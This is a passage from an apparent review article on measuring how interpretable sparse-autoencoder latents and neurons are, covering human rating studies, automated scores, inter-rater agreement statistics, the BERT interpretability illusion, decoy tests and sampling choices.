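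Suppose a latent responds to dogs' ears. The ears take up a small part of the photograph, so 70% of the pixels are cooler than average. Someone who clicks on an ear, at a point hotter than 94% of the pixels, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.94 − 0.70)/0.30 = 0.9. Someone who clicks on the dog's back, at a point hotter than 35% of the pixels, scores 0.25.

The formula gives a click on a point of average heat a score of 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. On the dog photograph, however, random clicks would average 0.40, because 70% would land in the cooler part and average 0.25, while the other 30% would average 0.75. This average is lower for latents that fire in smaller regions. That puts those latents at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why models with such latents did best.

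A bigger worry is that people may click on the main object whatever the latent is. The researchers chose latents that mattered to the model's classification of the photograph in the question, so many of these latents probably fire on its main object. Repeating the test with uninformative reference images would show how much clicking on the main object helps people answer correctly.

In the semanticity test, people write a short description of the latent and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The descriptions receive two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches close-up crops of the places where the latent fires, measured with CLIP, a model that compares text with images. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same latent are.

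### Six vision transformers

This time the latents did come from sparse autoencoders, one for the final layer of each of six models. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are general-purpose "foundation" models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. For each model, the team took 559 photographs covering a wide range of subjects and tested the three latents that mattered most to classifying each one. Across both tests they analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In a shorter account, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre report that 228 people took the clicking test, or about 40 per model.

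| Model | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The plausibility scores look similar because of how CLIP represents text and images. A description paired with the wrong latent scores about 0.19, so the models score roughly 0.06 to 0.08 above chance.

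ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on all three measures of interpretability. The team concludes that foundation models are less interpretable than models trained with labels. The evidence is fairly strong for DINOv2 and SigLIP but weaker for DINOv3 and CLIP, because the clicking scores depend on the method that draws the heatmaps. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of latents may also have favoured the models trained with labels. The team picked latents by their importance for classifying images, and a model that learned from category labels is likely to have latents that match categories people know.

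People's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, correlating at only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. The mismatch was clearest for DINOv2, since people were most confident about its latents but it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. A study that measured only confidence would have ranked DINOv2 first. The 2023 rubric for text latents also gives points for confidence, whether or not the interpretation is right.

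Models tended to be more interpretable when their latents' activity was concentrated in fewer pixels. The team measured this by applying the concentration formula from the earlier study to the heatmaps, with pixels in place of neurons, and found rank correlations of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Accuracy at classifying images had no significant relationship with any of these three measures, but with only six models, even a large correlation can fail to reach significance. Plausibility had a correlation of −0.77 with performance at dividing images into regions, which would be a strong trade-off if it held up in more models.

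The study didn't test neurons alongside these latents, so it can't show whether sparse autoencoders make vision transformers easier to understand. The scores also don't apply to whole dictionaries, because the study tested only the latents that mattered most to the classifier.

### Image similarity as the judge

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit of Inception v1 with people would cost about $25,000, so researchers soon tried to automate the forced choice. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version, in which a program picks whichever new image looks most like one of the strongly activating references. The program's choices matched people's reasonably well in the early layers of ResNet50 but less well in later ones, where the patterns are more abstract.

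*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, which does much better. It works like example-embedding scoring for text, but measures similarity with DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of which images look alike, and averages the probability of a correct choice over 20 questions. Its scores for single units correlated at 0.80 with people's scores. With about 30 people judging each unit, noise in their answers would have limited even a perfect program to a correlation of about 0.82.

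Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score's predictions. They used it to pick the 42 units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two networks. People had not judged any of these units before. They then recruited 236 people to take the test, and these people found the predicted easy units easier than random ones and the predicted hard units harder.

The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. In an exploratory comparison, two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored no better overall than the original layer, which seems to contradict the human results for latents. The findings may be compatible, since one concerns whole sparse-autoencoder dictionaries and the other concerns NMF latents matched to neurons. The program may also fail to measure something that people see.

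The elimination shortcut almost certainly affects the automated score too. The score compares each image with both the strongly and the weakly activating references, so it can reach the right answer by elimination. The human scores used to check it are affected by the same shortcut. A correlation close to the ceiling shows that the automated score reproduces the human scores, including the part that doesn't reflect understanding.

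*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) drops the weakly activating panel. Its program looks for the odd one out among images, much like the intruder test for text, and the paper applies it to both neurons and SAE latents. A second version checks whether a set of latents covers many distinct concepts. Scores for single latents can't show this, because a dictionary with a thousand copies of one clear latent would get an excellent average. Both versions depend on images looking alike, so they will probably underrate a latent for something like "objects used in a kitchen".

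Another approach uses image captions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had one model caption the squares. A language model then guessed from the captions what a latent responds to and predicted its activation on the squares of other images. The comparison with people covered only two latents, one for branches and one for water. On 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the agreement could be anywhere from weak to strong. The new score also did not correlate with an existing measure based on how similar a latent's top images are. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single automatic measure is enough.

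### What carries over to text

The most useful lesson for text is to measure the chance level instead of assuming it. For an intruder test, researchers could blank out the words and show judges only the pattern of highlights. Any accuracy above 20% would then come from the highlights, which they could report separately for each dictionary. The rule Chen found for telling real highlights from artificial ones suggests that this accuracy could differ a lot between dictionaries.

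Matching subjects should also be possible with text, although it would take more work. Colin and colleagues used category labels for every image, but someone working with web text would need another way to find a non-activating passage on the same subject, such as a model that measures how similar two passages are.

Pointing may work better in text than in images, because a sparse autoencoder gives every token an exact activation. Researchers wouldn't need to estimate a heatmap, which can differ depending on the method. A rater would read some activating examples and then click on the word in a new passage where they expect the latent to be most active. Like fuzzing, this would catch a rater who thinks a latent responds to mathematics in general when it actually responds to the word "the" in mathematical writing.

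Other findings are specific to images. Lay people did as well as specialists because nearly everyone can recognise a striped pattern or a dog's ear. Many text latents respond to programming languages, foreign scripts or encoded data, and a judge's knowledge should matter much more for those. People can also take in nine photographs in a few seconds but need far longer to read nine passages, so people judging text latents are more likely to skim and go by the subject alone.

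## Do raters agree, and do they see patterns that are not there?

Unlike a choice between two images, where researchers know the right answer, a rating of how interpretable a latent is can't be marked correct or incorrect. Researchers usually check it by asking a second person and seeing whether the two agree, but few studies of latents have done this. Even raters who agree may both be seeing a pattern that has nothing to do with the latent. In an experiment on the language model BERT, annotators reported a pattern in about a third of their judgements of randomly chosen sentences.

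### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can look impressive when nearly every item gets the same label. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 latents:

| | Rater B: interpretable | Rater B: not interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: interpretable | 89 | 5 |
| Rater A: not interpretable | 5 | 1 |

They agree on 90% of the latents. But each says "interpretable" 94% of the time, so they would agree on most latents even if they never looked at them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

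$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In the example, *p*ₑ is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887, and kappa is only 0.11. The raters rejected 11 latents between them, but they agreed on rejecting only one. If they had agreed on 45 interpretable latents and 45 uninterpretable ones, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

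Some researchers consider kappa too harsh when one label dominates. For this reason, *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), in which three people judged whether arguments were valid, reports a different statistic, Gwet's AC1. For two labels, AC1 takes chance agreement to be 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of "yes" answers. For the table above, AC1 is 0.89. Either 0.11 or 0.89 alone would mislead a reader, so it is best to publish the four counts.

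In *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to train sparse autoencoders, three people and the language model GPT-5-mini predicted when 30 latents would activate. The model's predictions matched people's 97.3% of the time, but the latents' resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. Each person made about 15 predictions per latent, so the match rate implies fewer than one disagreement for every two latents. If most latents had nearly the same high score, even these few disagreements would be enough to change their order.

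On a scale with several points, plain kappa treats 4 against 5 as no better than 1 against 5. Weighted kappa makes larger disagreements cost more:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first rater scores *i* and the second scores *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The weights are squared score differences, so scores of 4 and 5 get a weight of 1, while scores of 1 and 5 get a weight of 16.

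The intraclass correlation (ICC) works for any number of raters who score the same items. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the latents:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{latents}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{latents}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The second term is how much raters differ in strictness, and the third is everything else. If the three standard deviations on a 0–100 scale are 20, 10 and 20, the ICC is 400/900, or 0.44. Averaging four raters' scores divides the last two terms by four and raises the ICC to 0.76.

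In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) asked nine people to rate explanations of the components of two image networks on five-point scales. The average intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between raters, was about 0.06, which is very low. However, 78% of pairs of ratings for one network and 76% for the other were within a point of each other. Chouman and colleagues argue that the percentages show strong practical agreement, and that the ICC is low because experts apply stricter standards.

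The second argument may be partly right, but the first is weak. Suppose raters ignored the explanations and picked scores at random, with a 35% chance of a five, 40% of a four, 20% of a three and 5% of a two. Their scores would average 4.05, match exactly 32.5% of the time and be within a point 78.5% of the time. The real ratings averaged 4.01 and 4.05, and matched exactly 32.1% of the time for both networks. The raters may still have been careful, because if all the explanations were about equally good, they would have had few differences to agree on.

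### Who rated the latents

Most of the rating studies give no measure of agreement at all, usually because only one person judged each latent.

| Study | Raters | Who judged each latent | Evidence on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One author | The same author | None |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 5 people for one model, 7 for another | One person | None |
| *Jumping Ahead* | 5 people | Apparently one person | None |
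| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | Machine learning researchers | Not stated | None |
| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* | Two authors | Both, together | None, because they gave a joint verdict |
| Paulo and Belrose | Two authors | Both, for 40 latents | Correlation of 0.87 between intruder scores |
| *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* | Four people and two language models | All six | Average scores and similarity of descriptions |

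Researchers can measure agreement between raters only if the raters judge some of the same latents. Suppose researchers assign different latents to two raters at random, and one passes 80% of their latents while the other passes 50%. The second rater is probably stricter, but we can't tell whether the two would agree on any given latent.

Dividing the latents among raters still suits some purposes, such as comparing two types of autoencoder. In the study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, every rater judged latents from both types, so a strict rater was strict with both and the comparison stayed fair. A little overlap between the raters' shares would also have made it possible to measure agreement. Each of the five raters for the smaller model judged 30 latents. If each had judged ten more from a colleague's share, 50 latents would have had two independent ratings, for a third more work.

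### Two researchers and forty latents

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed agreement figures for latents. Its software agent writes an explanation that links what activates a latent to what the latent makes the model more likely to write. For example, one latent activates on text about tourism and makes the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu and Kauai.

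Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders independently judged the explanations of 40 latents without knowing the automatic scores. Each rated how plausible the explanation was from 1 to 5 and labeled the relation between the latent's input and its output as "Equivalent" (both express the same concept), "Shift" (they express different but connected concepts) or "Break" (there is no established connection).

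| Judgement | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected or rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, 1 to 5 | 92.5% within one point | Weighted kappa 0.841, Spearman 0.865 |
| Plausibility of at least 4 | 92.5% | Kappa 0.826 |
| Relation label | 70% | Kappa 0.576 |

Raters agreed closely on plausibility, but agreement would probably have been lower for a random sample of latents. Liu and colleagues deliberately included latents with low, middling and high automatic scores, and raters agree more easily on the order of items that differ a lot.

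The relation labels were harder to agree on. A kappa of 0.576 with 70% raw agreement implies that chance agreement was about 29%. With three labels, chance agreement can fall below a third only if the two people use the labels in different proportions, so they must have drawn the boundaries in different places. For example, one latent activates on discussions of game mechanics and promotes "balance" and "nerf" (to weaken something in a game). Liu and colleagues list it as a Shift, but someone could reasonably call it Equivalent. Their finding that 71% of 215 latents are not Equivalent depends on many such decisions, which they made with help from a language model.

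High agreement on plausibility also doesn't make the explanations accurate. The researchers judged finished explanations and never had to predict what a latent would do on new text. An explanation can be coherent and fit every example shown but fail on the next one. Two people could agree that "mathematics" is a plausible explanation of a latent that fires on "the" in mathematical writing. People's confidence in their descriptions of image latents was also only weakly related to how well the descriptions fitted.

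Agreement is better evidence of accuracy when the question is about something anyone can see. If three people agree that an image has no cat in it, they are almost certainly right. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image-generating model, three annotators compared images made before and after the researchers changed the activity of selected latents. They answered fixed questions without knowing which change the researchers had made. Over 1,524 pairs of images, kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.71 to 0.80. In one experiment, the annotators said the cat was absent from 100% of images after the researchers suppressed a cat latent, compared with 8.75% when the researchers changed nothing.

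### The BERT illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google describe a case they found by chance, in which people agreed on patterns that were misleading. They wanted to know what individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an older language model, responded to, so they looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly.

Neuron 221's top sentences followed a different pattern in each of three datasets. In a set of questions from Quora, they were about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out, such as a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets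 would have had a clear explanation of the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

To see how common this was, the team annotated sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's activations, and some sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were top sentences or drawn at random.

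| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. They counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

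Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow slice of language, distinctive enough that a simple classifier can tell from BERT's activations which dataset a sentence came from. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to have similar activations and resemble each other, even if the direction has no consistent meaning. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns where there may be none. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

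The second cause is the most worrying for anyone rating latents, because the annotators saw a real pattern. The sentences about songs do have something in common, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that the neuron represents songs.

Latents may be less prone to the illusion than these neurons. The BERT annotators saw only the top ten sentences, without highlighting to show which words mattered, and three matching sentences were enough to count as a pattern. A dashboard with highlighted tokens and weaker activations makes it harder for a rater to settle on an overly simple pattern. But if all the examples come from one dataset, the rater still can't tell whether the pattern holds elsewhere. It takes little work to check a second dataset, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend.

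### Testing raters with decoys

The BERT study's 29 sets of random sentences were decoys, with no pattern for raters to find. Two people judged each set, and they reported a pattern in 19 of the 58 judgements, a false-alarm rate of 33%. Some of these patterns were probably real similarities between sentences from a narrow dataset, but they could not have been evidence about a neuron.

Few rating studies of latents seem to have used decoys. The nearest equivalent is an image study in which Colin and colleagues gave people uninformative reference images, and the people still beat chance. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* tested for the opposite error, missing what is there, by hiding eight known fallacies among the arguments. The three annotators caught seven, seven and six of them. A similar test for latents would include some whose meaning a program can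 confirm, like the one for Arabic script.

A decoy test for latents needs false dashboards that look like real ones. Researchers could build them from latents with similar firing rates, taking one passage per latent and keeping its real highlighting. Each passage then looks natural, but no single latent connects them. This is better than using random passages with random highlighting, which would be too easy to spot. Researchers could also build mixed dashboards, with half the passages from one latent and half from another, to see whether raters notice the two meanings. The raters should know that decoys exist but not how many there are.

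Suppose a rater sees 150 real latents and 50 decoys, and calls 120 of the latents (80%) and 15 of the decoys (30%) interpretable. The false-alarm rate is 30%. If the rater recognises every clear latent and otherwise says "interpretable" 30% of the time, the share *r* of clear latents satisfies

$$0.80 = r + (1-r)\times 0.30$$

which gives *r* ≈ 0.71. Fifty decoys don't pin this down exactly. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 17% to 43%, so *r* could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.76, even before allowing for chance in which latents the rater saw.

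In the BERT study, individual annotators found patterns in 84% of their judgements of neurons and 91% of their judgements of random directions. Correcting for the 33% false-alarm rate lowers these figures to 76% and 86%, so random directions still score higher. The correction also depends on the kind of decoy. Random sentences measure how often people find patterns in unrelated text. Measuring how often they find real similarities that are unrelated to the unit would require decoys whose sentences resemble each other for some other reason.

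A similar statistical method judges latents without people. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses "knockoffs", artificial copies that behave statistically like real latents but have no connection of their own to a task's labels. A latent counts as a discovery only if it is sufficiently more useful than its copy. The paper suggests that researchers could then report that at most 10% of their 129 discoveries are false. This is slightly too strong, because the method limits the false share on average, not in every set of results. The method tests whether a latent is relevant to a task, and a relevant latent may still make no sense to anyone.

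### Changing the display changes the rating

The score raters give a latent can change a lot depending on how the latent is displayed. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* tested this on 100 random latents from the image model DINOv3, using three programs that each generated four images per latent. MACO adjusts an image until it activates the latent strongly. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce strongly activating images. EnergyDPS, the paper's own method, steers an image generator directly towards images that activate the latent.

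Raters saw each set of four images without the method's name. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. These are the average scores:

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
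| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The paper's overall human average is about one point higher for EnergyDPS than for either alternative, even though the latents were the same in every column. Person 3 gave almost every MACO set the lowest possible score, while Person 1 rated MACO nearly as highly as EnergyDPS. With Person 3 as the rater, a study using MACO and a study using EnergyDPS would have reached opposite conclusions about whether DINOv3's latents are interpretable.

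(The paper's overall human averages, 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, don't quite match the averages of the four people's scores, which are 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88. EnergyDPS is well ahead either way, but the order of the other two changes.)

A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean people understood the latent better. Under the scoring guide, raters give a 1 if the images are "too unclear or uninformative", so the rating partly measures picture quality. Image generators are good at producing clear pictures of familiar things, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs may favour natural-looking images over unusual patterns the model relies on. They didn't include decoys, ask raters to predict activations, or show them sets of real photographs, which are the most common display and beat synthetic images in forced-choice tests by Borowski and colleagues.

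Those forced-choice tests can also show whether one display helps people more than another. People picked the right image 73% of the time when they saw one strongly activating photograph, and over 90% of the time when they saw nine photographs from each extreme. They also answered correctly almost four seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. The larger display can't have improved accuracy merely by looking nicer, although some of the improvement may come from people ruling out wrong answers.

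Nobody seems to have tested displays for text in this way. Raters in *Sparse Feature Circuits* tended to name the topic and miss the grammar. This may be due partly to the layout, which put lists of tokens before the passages, or to the instructions. The researchers suggest trying different instructions. Asking "Is there a grammatical pattern?" might help, though it could also prompt raters to find one that isn't there.

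### Do experts see more?

Experts could find more real patterns than lay people because they know more, or more false ones because they expect latents to mean something. The available studies can't settle this, because none gives both groups the same latents and decoys.

Experts do seem to be stricter in some settings. In the study by Chouman and colleagues, experts gave average scores of 3.76 and 3.75 for the two networks, while beginners gave 4.17 and 4.40. But strictness is different from accuracy, and a rater who rejected everything would be stricter still. Suppose a second rater joins the decoy test above and passes 65% of the latents and 5% of the decoys. A standard measure of how well someone tells two groups apart is

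$$d' = z(\text{share of latents passed}) - z(\text{share of decoys passed})$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The first rater, who passed 80% and 30%, has a *d*′ of 1.37. The second has a *d*′ of 2.03, so the second rater is better at telling latents from decoys despite passing fewer latents. Without the decoys, we would know only that one rater was more generous.

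Machine learning experts can also see patterns that aren't there. Bolukbasi and colleagues did their own annotating and found patterns in random sentences. The two authors who rated attention latents thought they had probably been overconfident about some latents that had several meanings.

This expertise also doesn't guarantee that people notice more of the real patterns. The machine learning researchers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* missed grammatical patterns, and specialists had no advantage in the forced-choice test with images. Knowledge of the subject matter probably helps more. For example, someone who reads Korean can see whether a latent responds to place names or to every Korean noun. For a dictionary trained on web text, a programmer, a linguist and a few people who read other languages may therefore be more useful raters than several people who have each looked at thousands of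 latents.

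## How should latents, examples and ratings be sampled to judge a whole dictionary?

Even a rater who never saw a false pattern could judge only a few hundred latents, so a claim about a whole dictionary depends on which latents the researchers picked, which examples they showed and how they averaged the ratings. It also depends on what they wanted to estimate, because most of a dictionary's latents can be interpretable even when most of its firings aren't.

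### Latents, firings and behaviour

A rating study might estimate any of three quantities. The latent share is the share of latents that are interpretable. The firing share is the share of all firings that come from interpretable latents. The behaviour share is how much of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions the interpretable latents account for. If latent *i* fires on a share *p*ᵢ of tokens, and *I*ᵢ is 1 when the latent is interpretable and 0 when it isn't, then for *n* latents

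$$\text{latent share} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i I_i \qquad\qquad \text{firing share} = \frac{\sum_i p_i I_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents. Fifty of them fire on 20% of tokens each, and the other 9,950 fire on 0.1% each, so a typical token activates about ten frequent latents and ten rare ones. If raters understand 80% of the rare latents and none of the frequent ones, they understand 80% of all latents but only 40% of firings. If they also understand all the frequent latents, the share of latents they understand barely changes, but the share of firings rises to 90%. A random sample of 30 latents would usually not show this difference, because 86% of such samples contain no frequent latents.

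Real dictionaries contain latents like these. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts very frequent latents in language models into six kinds. Some track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, which a rater could notice from the snippets. "Alphabet" latents promote many tokens that start with the same letter, so a rater would need to see the promoted tokens to recognize them. Another kind is described geometrically, as lying almost entirely along the few directions in which the activations vary most. Whether the frequent latents count as interpretable depends heavily on the definition, and so does the firing share.

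The share of behaviour that understandable latents account for can also differ from their share of firings. Some frequent latents track parts of the activation that adjust how confident the model is but hardly affect which token it predicts. If people can't understand these latents, many firings go unexplained, but perhaps not much of the model's behaviour.

Nobody seems to have measured the behaviour share well. Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with their dictionary's reconstruction. With 4,096 latents, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally gets from the layer, and with 131,072 it kept 94.5%. But these figures count every latent, including those that make no sense to people. The team also considers them overestimates because the baseline, a model without the layer, is especially bad.

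The strictest prediction test, which runs the model on activations predicted from the explanations, would come closer. The team estimated in 2023 that doing this naively for 100,000 latents would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single 4,096-token passage.

### What happens when researchers leave latents out

Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 dead latents and 292 very rare ones before rating any, leaving 3,636 of the 4,096. If 80% of the remaining latents were interpretable and none of the excluded ones were, the share of interpretable latents in the whole dictionary would be 0.80 × 3,636 / 4,096, or 71%.

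The drop would be much larger for other dictionaries. In Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents, only 12 million were alive, so the same 80% would fall to 28%. In Neel Nanda's replication, more than half of the latents belonged to the very rare group, so the figure would fall below 40%.

These exclusions barely change the firing share. Each of the 292 rare latents fired on fewer than one token in a million, so together they add fewer than 0.0003 firings per token. Excluding frequent latents can change it much more. Colin and colleagues dropped latents that were active on more than 10% of image patches, which removed between about 7 and 90 candidates from each of their six dictionaries. Ninety latents are at most about 2% of any of these dictionaries. But each autoencoder keeps 38 latents active per patch, so 90 latents that each fire on more than 10% of patches account for at least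 9 of those 38 firings on average, or 24%.

Sometimes a test's requirements exclude some latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the scoring method of SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. The method needs some of a latent's strongest activations and a separate set of other activations, so the researchers discard any latent that has no activations left after they remove the strongest ones. The filters in Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test similarly removed as many as 79% of latents.

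It is reasonable to exclude dead latents and latents with very few examples, because a dead latent can't mislead anyone about what the model is doing and a rater can't judge a latent from two examples. But readers need to know how many latents were excluded to tell how much of the dictionary is usable, and only some papers make that number easy to find.

### Do frequent latents make more sense than rare ones?

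Bricken and colleagues plotted histograms of latents' firing rates and often found two humps. In one dictionary, the lower hump was around one token in 10 million and the upper one around one in 100,000. Anecdotally, almost all latents in the upper hump were interpretable and almost none in the lower one were. They suspected that the lower hump came from the way the autoencoder trains, because more of these latents stopped firing altogether with longer training.

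If that is right, a firing-rate cut-off removes mostly junk. But the humps overlapped in large dictionaries trained with a strong sparsity penalty, and the team needed two more statistics about each latent's weights to separate them. Rarer latents that seemed to be real also kept appearing as dictionaries grew. A cut-off of one in a million would discard a clear latent for an obscure programming language along with the junk.

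The protein study *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* found that almost no latents with high firing rates were crisply interpretable. The researchers discovered this after a comparison of stable and unstable latents showed no difference, apparently because both groups had high firing rates. They then drew 50 latents from each of three bands between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing rate. They chose this range partly because it looked more promising, so the share of interpretable latents in the sample probably overstates the share in the whole dictionary.

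In contrast, *From What to How* (2025) found that latents from the image model CLIP tended to be clearer if they fired more often. But it measured clarity automatically from the 20 images that activate each latent most, which could produce the correlation by itself. For a latent that fires on 100,000 images, the top 20 are the most extreme 0.02%, while for one that fires on 40, they are half of all the images it responds to. We would expect the first set to look more uniform even if the two latents were equally coherent overall.

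The three results would fit a pattern in which interpretability peaks at some intermediate frequency and is lower for the rarest and most frequent latents. This pattern is a guess, because each result comes from a different kind of model and a different measure of interpretability.

### Choosing examples for one latent

The choice of examples can matter as much as the choice of latents. In the earlier example, 9,000 of a latent's 10,000 firings fall in the lowest of eleven equal activation intervals. Those 9,000 have an average activation of 0.3, while the other ten intervals hold 100 firings each, with an average activation of 4. Suppose the explanation fits every firing in the upper ten intervals but only 20% of those in the lowest.

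| How the researchers choose examples | Share that fits the explanation |
|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 100% |
| Equal numbers from each interval | 93% |
| In proportion to activation | 68% |
| Equal numbers from each decile | 28% |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. Sampling by decile gives every firing equal weight, so it suits the firing share. Sampling in proportion to activation is closer to the behaviour share, because strong activations usually change the model's predictions more. Sampling from equal intervals helps find the activation level at which an explanation stops working, but the average across intervals doesn't correspond to any of the three shares.

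Judging only the strongest examples can also let vague explanations score well. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that this method measures only the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept. An explanation like "English text" is therefore not penalised for also fitting text that doesn't activate the latent. The paper calls the measured share recall because it treats the explanation as the predictor, whereas in Klotz and colleagues' terms it is precision, because they treat the latent as the predictor.

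*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the best-known latent is like the one in the table. Anthropic named it after the Golden Gate Bridge because of its strongest examples, but most of the time when it is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test suggests a milder problem, since they found that latents remained somewhat interpretable across the whole activation spectrum. However, their judges only had to spot the odd one out, and weak activations may share a loose theme that the latent's name doesn't describe.

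Many automated tests mix several kinds of example. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), SAEBench takes 12 passages around a latent's strongest activations, 7 more sampled in proportion to activation, and 10 at random. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, draws activating examples from the deciles of activation strength and adds 20 random non-activating ones.

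### Why "never fires" is such a good prediction

Nearly all latents fire on very little text, which makes it slow to test an explanation on random text. Random text still seems like the fairest test, since it shows how the latent behaves in ordinary use. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2019) describes the same problem at Google, where people reviewed videos for rare policy violations. It estimates that roughly 100 positive cases are needed to keep the relative error to 20% or less. For a latent that fires on one token in 10,000, a rater would have to read about a million tokens to find that many.

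Researchers therefore include far more activating text than would occur naturally. Bricken and colleagues tested each explanation on sixty short examples, of which only ten were random. They then tried to undo the imbalance by weighting. Random examples got a weight of 1, and an example from an activation interval got

$$w = (\text{firing rate}) \times (\text{share of firings in that interval})$$

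For a latent that fires on one token in 10,000, each example outside the random group weighs at most 0.0001. The fifty such examples together weigh at most 0.005, while the random examples together weigh 10, so more than 99.9% of the weight falls on text where the latent is almost always off.

The weighting is mathematically correct but makes the test nearly useless. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts every firing of this latent but also wrongly predicts firing on 0.1% of other tokens. It makes ten mistakes in 10,000 tokens. Someone who always predicts "never fires" makes only one, and so scores better without knowing anything about the latent. Bricken and colleagues noticed that the weighting favoured explanations of what a latent *doesn't* respond to, and they put the weighted scores in an appendix. With the weights, many latents scored close to zero. Neurons were less affected because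 they were active on nearly half of the random tokens.

The problem also affects unweighted tests that contain a lot of random text. SAEBench uses 15 of its 29 passages to write the explanation and 14 to score it. If all 15 are activating passages, as their purpose suggests, ten of the 14 scoring passages are random. Always answering "no" would then be about 71% accurate.

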